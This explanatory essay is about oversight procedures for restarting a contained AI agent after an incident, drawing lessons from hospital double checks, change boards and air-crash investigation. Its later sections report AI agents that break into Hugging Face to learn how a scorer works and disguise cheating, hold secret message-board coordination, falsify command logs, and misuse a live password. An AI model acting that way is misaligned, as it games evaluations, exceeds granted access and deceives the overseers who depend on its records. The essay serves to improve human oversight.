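Hospitals use a second checker mainly to catch honest mistakes. Before one nurse gives a medicine, another confirms that the patient, drug and dose are right. For opioids and other controlled drugs, the second nurse also helps prevent theft, much as a second clerk does in bookkeeping.

In an independent check, the second nurse works out what the patient should receive without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the first nurse says something that may influence the second. A medication safety officer quoted in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) gave the example of a nurse who asks "can you check this morphine?" instead of "what is this?"

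Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched how nurses checked medicines at a children's hospital in Sydney. Their study, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), covers 5,140 doses given by 298 nurses. Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of these doses, but only 36 received one. Another 3,296 received a prompted check, and the remaining 231 received an incomplete check or none.

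A reviewer then compared each dose with the child's records, without knowing how the nurses had checked it. About 41% of the double-checked doses contained at least one error, compared with 42% of those without a full double check. Most of the errors were minor. Potentially moderate or serious errors occurred in 11% of the double-checked doses and 13% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

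This is good evidence that a required, prompted check adds little, but it does not rule out a modest benefit. The comparison group was small, and the estimate is compatible with anything from 35% lower odds of an error to 21% higher odds. The study also could not separately test the check that the policy specified, because with only 36 cases the researchers had to count independent and prompted checks together.

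More surprisingly, the odds of an error were 29% lower when nurses chose to ask for a second nurse. They did this for 416 of the 1,577 doses for which policy did not require one. Only seven of these checks were independent, so prompted checks may help when a nurse has a particular doubt and a colleague takes the request seriously. Or the nurses who asked may have been more careful in the first place. For instance, they were less likely to be doing something else at the same time. The researchers adjusted for this but could not adjust for every such difference.

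For an AI agent, this would favour letting responders call in a second person whenever they are unsure. It would not help when responders are confidently wrong, because they would see no need to ask. OpenAI's responders probably would not have asked in July 2026, because they had reason to think they had fixed the fault.

Alain Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 other hospital studies in 2020 and judged the evidence insufficient to settle whether independent checks work. According to Halligan and colleagues' account of the review, only three of the studies were of good quality. One found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no significant association, and one measured only whether nurses followed the procedure.

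The study with no significant association was a simulation in which researchers planted errors for 43 pairs of nurses to find. Among pairs assigned to a single check, 91% missed a wrong dose, compared with 67% of those assigned to a double check. The two groups handled different drugs, and the sample was too small for a firm conclusion. However, nurses in the study found the planted errors more often through independent checks than through prompted ones, which is the most direct hospital evidence that independence helps.

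The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), which advises on preventing medication errors, replied to the review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. ISMP accepts that good studies are scarce but defends judicious use of the checks. This is reasonable if the checks really are independent and hospitals reserve them for dangerous drugs. Judging by the Sydney nurses, the first condition is hard to meet.

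### Making a second check independent

Part of the difficulty is that policies often don't explain what independence means. Halligan and colleagues obtained usable policies from 82 English hospital trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals. Of these policies, 63% required the second check to be independent, but only 26% explained how to do this or why it mattered. Of the 48 medication safety officers the researchers also surveyed, only 4% thought that staff always followed the policy, while 29% chose "most of the time" and 33% "some of the time". These are the officers' impressions, not observations of nurses at work.

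Better instructions may not be enough. The Sydney hospital had a detailed policy with a flow chart, and its nurses still prompted one another almost every time. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists obstacles including interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk is low. It also warns that a documented check may not have been independent. Two signatures on a restart form likewise do not show whether the second person examined the evidence or accepted the first person's account.

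This evidence is only about adding a second person, because the first nurse always remains involved, so it neither supports nor undermines excluding that nurse. But prompting could weaken an exclusion rule just as easily. An outside approver who starts with the responders' summary has been prompted, like a nurse who has just heard the word "morphine", even if nobody else signs the form.

Independent checks are in some ways easier to achieve when restarting an agent than on a hospital ward. Nurses check medicines many times a day, often in a hurry, and the task can become automatic, whereas a company rarely restores a contained agent and can usually wait. A ward also has no simple way to stop one nurse from telling another what is in the syringe, but a company's approval software could hide the responders' report until the approver has read the raw logs and entered her own account of what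 went wrong.

Other features of a restart make it harder to check than a drug dose. The second nurse can compare the syringe with a prescription, which is usually right. An approver has no such document describing a sound repair, and may need the responders' help to understand the logs. She could ask them factual questions, such as what a field in the log means, before hearing what they think caused the incident.

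Independent work also takes time. Even the mostly prompted checks in Sydney took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, and Westbrook and colleagues estimated that this added up to 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital. Halligan and colleagues cite other research in which double-checking delayed critical medicines. One of the safety officers they surveyed wanted a single check for ready-made intravenous products, so that nurses would take the remaining double checks more seriously. The same reasoning supports saving the independent review of an agent for the last stage of restoring its autonomy.

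## Change-advisory boards and post-incident reviews

Many software companies already have a change-advisory board, an outside group that approves changes to live systems, and hold a structured review after an incident. A company could let its board decide when an AI agent restarts, or make the restart wait for the review. Surveys suggest that boards slow teams down without making releases safer, but the surveys did not cover restarts. Reviews can uncover far more than boards can, but they often finish after the system is running again.

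### How a change-advisory board works

Change-advisory boards spread with ITIL, a set of practices for running computer services that the British government began publishing in the late 1980s. A developer who wants to change a live system files a request that describes the change, its risks, the tests it has passed and how to undo it. Routine low-risk changes are usually approved in advance. Other changes go to a board, which often meets weekly, where people from operations, security and the business approve the change, refuse it or ask for more work. Urgent repairs go to a smaller emergency group, though engineers sometimes make the repair first and file the request afterwards.

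The dental company's responders would have used the emergency route to cancel the password and block large deletions, so the full board would have seen the repair only after it was in place. Restoring the agent's permissions might not reach the board at all, because it requires no code changes. A company that wants its board to control restarts therefore needs a rule that counts restored autonomy as a change.

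### What software teams report about outside approval

DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme that Google bought in 2018, has surveyed software professionals almost every year since 2014. It compares teams on how often they release, how long a finished change takes to reach users, what share of their changes cause a failure, and how quickly they restore service afterwards.

*Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reports the early results. Teams said whether they needed outside approval for every change, needed it only for high-risk changes, relied on peer review, or had no approval process. Those that needed approval from a manager or board released less often, delivered changes more slowly and took longer to restore service, and their failure rate was no lower. The book concluded that outside approval was worse than having no approval process.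 But requiring approval only for high-risk changes, which is closer to a rule about restarts, had no relationship with performance.

DORA's 2019 report, based on about 1,000 responses, similarly found that respondents whose significant changes needed sign-off from a board or senior manager were 2.6 times more likely to be among the lowest performers. It again found no evidence that formal approval reduced failures. People who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be among the highest performers, so some of the harm may come from confusing procedures, which a company can fix without abolishing the board.

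Like the older reports, DORA's online guide to change approval recommends peer review during development, backed by automated tests. DORA's 2025 report on software development with AI linked AI use to faster delivery but less stable releases, and presented strong automated testing as one of the remedies. A board that meets weekly would struggle to read everything that teams using AI produce.

*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a study by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), analysed about a million changes that financial firms made during 2019. Change-advisory boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none that year. The FCA thought this cast doubt on the boards' value as a check. It also found that firms making smaller, more frequent releases had more success with their releases.

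A change-advisory board can approve most changes and still be useful. Suppose 5% of the changes a board reviews are bad, and it refuses 70% of those and 2% of the good ones. It would approve about 95% of all changes. Developers may also prepare more carefully because they expect questions, and a board that sends a request back for more work may never record a rejection. Still, the board in this example would refuse about 11 of every 200 changes, so a board that reviewed hundreds and refused none was probably either adding very little or helping in ways the approval rate doesn't measure.

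### Why the surveys cannot show cause

DORA's respondents describe their approval process and their results in the same questionnaire, at one point in time. An engineer who resents the board may remember its delays better than the failures it prevented. Large companies with old systems may have both a board and releases that would be slow even without it.

Companies also set up boards because their releases keep failing, and this can hide any benefit the boards bring. Suppose that without boards, 20% of changes would fail at companies with fragile systems and 10% at companies with sturdy ones. If only the fragile companies have boards, and the boards halve their failures, both groups report 10%. A survey would find no relationship between boards and failures even though the boards worked. DORA's researchers test relationships that earlier theory predicts, which makes a chance result less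 likely but does not solve this problem. Solving it would require a study that introduces or removes boards at random, or at least follows the same teams before and after a change of procedure.

The FCA's records are less exposed to faulty memory, but it did not assign boards at random either.

### How restoring an agent differs from a release

DORA's main explanation for the poor results is that outside approval makes changes queue. Developers then bundle them into large releases, which are harder to test and repair. A company that restores a contained agent three times a year has no such queue. Two days of review per restart would add up to six days of delay a year, whereas the same two-day delay on every release could stop its developers from working normally.

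A restart is also more likely to go wrong than a typical release, because the agent has just shown that it can do damage. Developers can usually undo a faulty release by reinstalling the previous version, but they can't recall patient records that an agent has sent to a stranger.

The slower recovery that DORA linked to outside approval is less worrying for agents than it looks, because DORA measured how long users waited for a working service. The dental clinics had a working service again once the responders had restored the database and re-entered the bookings, while the coding agent was still off. A company can therefore restore service quickly and take longer to restore the agent's autonomy.

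One weakness of change-advisory boards also applies to restoring an agent's autonomy. Board members often know little about the system and read a summary written by the people who want approval. A weekly meeting with thirty requests on the agenda is also poorly suited to working out what an agent will do the next time it gets stuck.

In its 2019 report, DORA suggested that boards should coordinate teams, help them improve their procedures, and weigh in on decisions that trade business risk against speed. Restoring an agent's autonomy is a decision of that last kind. DORA's good evidence against sending every change to a board is therefore only a weak reason to keep a serious restart away from one.

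### Does peer review separate duties?

DORA prefers an arrangement in which a developer other than the author reviews each change and records an approval in the team's software. Automated tests then run, and only an automated process can install the change. *Accelerate* presents this as a way to satisfy separation of duties, even when the reviewer is on the author's team. The arrangement does meet the ordinary definition of separation of duties, and it also satisfies the four-eyes rule.

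A review satisfies an exclusion rule only if the reviewer comes from outside the response group. At the dental company, a fourth developer who had slept through the night would qualify, but her sympathy for close colleagues might bring back some of the bias the rule is meant to remove.

With peer review, at least one person involved in the decision can read the code, which many board members can't. Automated tests give the same result however tired or hopeful the team is, but someone has to choose the tests. If the responders write tests only for stray passwords, the agent can pass every one and still look for passwords elsewhere. A company could keep most of DORA's arrangement but require, for restarts, that the reviewer took no part in the response and that someone other than the responders wrote at least one of the tests.

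### Blameless reviews

A reviewer or board can judge only what it hears about, and companies learn most about an incident through the post-incident review. In *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), the engineers who keep Google's services running describe their version, the postmortem, as a written record of the incident, its impact, the response, the causes and the work needed to prevent a repeat. Any data loss requires one, so the dental company's deletion would qualify.

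Google's post-incident reviews are "blameless", meaning that the writers look for contributing causes without accusing any person or team, and assume that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. The responders normally write the review, and senior engineers check whether it is complete and whether the analysis of causes goes deep enough. Responders therefore lead the inquiry into their own work, which suits a document meant for learning because they know what happened and have no punishment to fear.

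Reviewers should assume good intentions only of the staff, not of the agent. If the reviewers at the dental company write that the agent used the password because it was trying to be helpful, they have assumed an answer to one of the main questions in deciding whether to restore its autonomy.

People could be less frank in a review that also decides whether to restart the agent. In a meeting held only to learn, the dental company's on-call engineer has little reason to hide that she ignored the failed logins. If the same meeting decides whether the agent returns, her admission could keep it off for another month, and the head of product is in the room. She might leave it out, or sincerely decide that it was irrelevant.

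Some evidence suggests that the setting affects what people admit. For *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson studied eight hospital units, expecting the better-led teams to make fewer drug errors. Those teams had more errors on record, and she concluded that their nurses were more willing to report them. The sample was tiny, and the study was about leadership, not about who makes the final decision. The bank's loan officers reported more bad news when they expected a successor to find it, which shows that candour can also come from pressure.

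If a company keeps the two meetings apart, the approver may never hear about the logins. The company can avoid this by passing on facts about the agent and its surroundings without saying who overlooked them. The approver needs to know that the agent tried other passwords in the previous month, but not which engineer scrolled past the entries. In a firm of twelve people she will probably guess who it was, so the managing director would also have to promise that nobody will suffer for what they told the review, and keep that promise.

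### Aviation's separate investigators

Air safety has separated investigation from decision-making for decades. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and makes recommendations, but it can't order anyone to follow them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control, decides what to change. The law also keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages.

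The same concern about candour shaped aviation's system for reporting near-misses. When the FAA started a programme in 1975 for pilots and controllers to report their own mistakes, many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. The FAA handed the programme to NASA the next year. NASA removes the names from the reports and has no power over anyone's licence.

In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The final report, NTSB (2026), lists 74 findings and 50 safety recommendations. NTSB investigators criticised the FAA, which they could hardly have done so freely if they had worked for it. The head of the FAA then had to answer the findings before senators (*Testimony of Bryan Bedford, FAA Administrator*).

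The case also shows the drawback of an investigator who can only advise. One contributing factor was that the FAA had not acted on earlier recommendations for avoiding collisions, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*. Congress has since considered a bill that would require the agencies involved to act on the new recommendations. Separation did not guarantee frank witnesses either. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told lawmakers that many people had been afraid to talk to her investigators.

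Companies restarting agents could copy this separation and reduce its main weakness by requiring the approver to answer every recommendation in writing before the agent restarts. The approver could reject a recommendation but would have to give a reason that others could check later. The reviewers would stay independent of the decision, and nobody could ignore their report and restart the agent.

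### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed outside review of an AI incident so far followed the Hugging Face break-in. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the reviewers worked. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. The three agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July, spent six days at its offices over three visits, and published on 26 August.

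OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, though virtually all the material the investigators examined dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. The investigators could describe the general terms of their work and state whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed explanation. They reported no such removal. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000.

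They worked on seven agreed questions. Six were very similar to questions METR had proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI requested the seventh, about whether the test itself had encouraged the misbehaviour. The table compares the inquiry's scope with what someone deciding on a restart would want to know.

| What an approver would ask | In scope? |
|---|---|
| What did the agents do, and in what order? | Yes |
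| What reasons did they give, and did they hide anything? | Yes |
| Did the test encourage the behaviour? | Yes |
| Was it part of a wider pattern? | No |
| Would the agents have done worse in other circumstances? | No |
| How did training produce the behaviour? | No |
| Will the planned repairs work? | No |

Wijk and colleagues' findings would have changed a restart decision. OpenAI had first described the break-in as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers within hours of meeting on their message board. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. Securing the answers better would not have removed that motive.

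The researchers also traced much of the cheating to impossible tasks. The test's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into by the permitted method, and agents given such a task looked widely for another way to score. An approver could have required OpenAI to remove those tasks before running the test again. Forlini (2026) noticed in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's own report leaves out the prompt it gave the agents. The outside investigators reported that the prompt clearly allowed only one route into each target, so the agents were not simply filling a gap in their instructions.

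The investigators also found that some agents had learned to run one command while the record showed another. About 7% of the transcripts contained such false entries. Those they found were all small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones. An approver who works from raw logs should therefore compare them with evidence the agent can't reach, such as logs kept by a separate network device.

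### How far the investigators trusted their own work

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and more than a million message-board entries, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. Sol made errors, some of which they were slow to notice, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no sign that Sol lied to them, but were not confident they would have caught a lie. They had no access to the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had also made inaccessible to its own researchers.

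Using Sol breaks the principle behind an exclusion rule, even though no person involved in the incident approved anything. A company that bars its responders from judging a restart should also bar the contained model, and preferably closely related models, from analysing the evidence. It could use another developer's model instead, but it would have to give that model access to confidential records.

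The investigators' findings improved considerably with more time. They and OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they found gaps in the data, and they substantially revised the report each time. Greenblatt wrote that their understanding of what the agents were trying to do "shifted greatly" on the last visit, when they received a much fuller set of records. If OpenAI had needed a decision after two days, the investigators would have based their advice on an understanding they later abandoned.

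### Was the investigation independent?

In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) give OpenAI credit for inviting outsiders but object that it chose the investigators and decided what they saw. Some readers went further and said the investigators' report should not be called independent. They pointed out that OpenAI could redact it, had supplied the computing resources, and could decline to invite the same people next time.

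The terms were better than the harshest criticism suggests. The investigators refused payment, announced in advance how they would disclose redactions, and published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. In Gujarat, by comparison, plants both chose and paid their pollution auditors. Other reviews have had weaker protection on paper. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed part of that report for METR. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But readers see only the reviews that a company allows to be published, so a good record among those is weak evidence about how companies use a veto.

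The limits on scope did more damage than the redactions. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, OpenAI's agents had built earlier message boards on public websites while doing ordinary web searches, and OpenAI knew of this before the Hugging Face attack but kept it out of the investigation. He infers what OpenAI knew partly from visits to one of the sites from OpenAI's network addresses just before the activity stopped. If he is right, the finding about impossible tasks was incomplete, and the investigators could not have discovered the gap. Agents with harmless, solvable tasks had also started to communicate in secret, so an approver who required OpenAI to fix the test would have expected too much from that fix.

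The investigators seem to have reached their own conclusions on the questions they could ask. When deciding whether to restart an agent, the questions that were outside their scope matter more than any sentence OpenAI might have cut. OpenAI's later arrangement for embedded assessors adds rules on conflicts of interest and a procedure for disputes, but each assessor still works within an agreed scope.

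Cotra herself argued that investigations should not depend on companies inviting investigators or sharing data voluntarily. Two other critics, Arnold and Llerena, want a federal body modelled on the NTSB that could compel documents and testimony, Common Dreams reported. Such a body would solve the problem of who picks the investigators but, like the NTSB, would leave the decision about restoring the agent's autonomy to someone else.

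### What a review could add before a restart

METR had asked for much more than it got. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log every such incident and have outsiders lead, or at least closely review, in-depth investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. They might also retrain a model without part of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. One of METR's questions is whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address the root causes, which is almost exactly what an approver has to decide.

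The result may favour the agent. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on model forensics, argues that a harmful act alone does not prove that a model has harmful aims. In most published cases where researchers looked further into worrying behaviour, they found a benign explanation. The dental company's agent may have used the live password because it was following an old set-up guide. If a reviewer finds the guide, removes it and sees the agent stop trying passwords, the company can restore the agent's autonomy sooner and with better reason than if everyone merely felt reassured.

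METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. The limited one at OpenAI took four weeks from agreement to publication. In the earlier worked example, each day without the agent costs $50,000, and a single approver lets a bad repair through in 6% of decisions. Keeping the agent off for a four-week inquiry would cost $1.4 million. Even if the inquiry caught every bad repair that the approver missed, it would pay for itself only if a wrongful restart cost more than about $23 million. A six-day review that caught them all would cost $300,000 and pay for itself if a wrongful restart cost more than $5 million. If the review caught only half of them, it would break even at $10 million, the cost of a wrongful restart in the example.

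Few companies that run an office agent risk losing $23 million from one restart, but a developer whose agents can break into other companies may well run that risk.

The agent doesn't have to stay off for the whole inquiry. METR suggests starting with narrower investigations that establish the basic facts quickly. Air safety investigators can also make recommendations before an inquiry ends. The NTSB took about a year to finish its inquiry into the Washington collision, but within six weeks it urged the FAA to keep helicopters off the route when certain runways were in use. The FAA then restricted the traffic without waiting for the final report.

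The dental company could hold its review during the week when the agent may only read code and logs. An engineer from another team could lead the review, starting with the previous month's access records, which contain the other password attempts. The approver would then know about those attempts before deciding whether the agent may change anything, and the review would add no delay.
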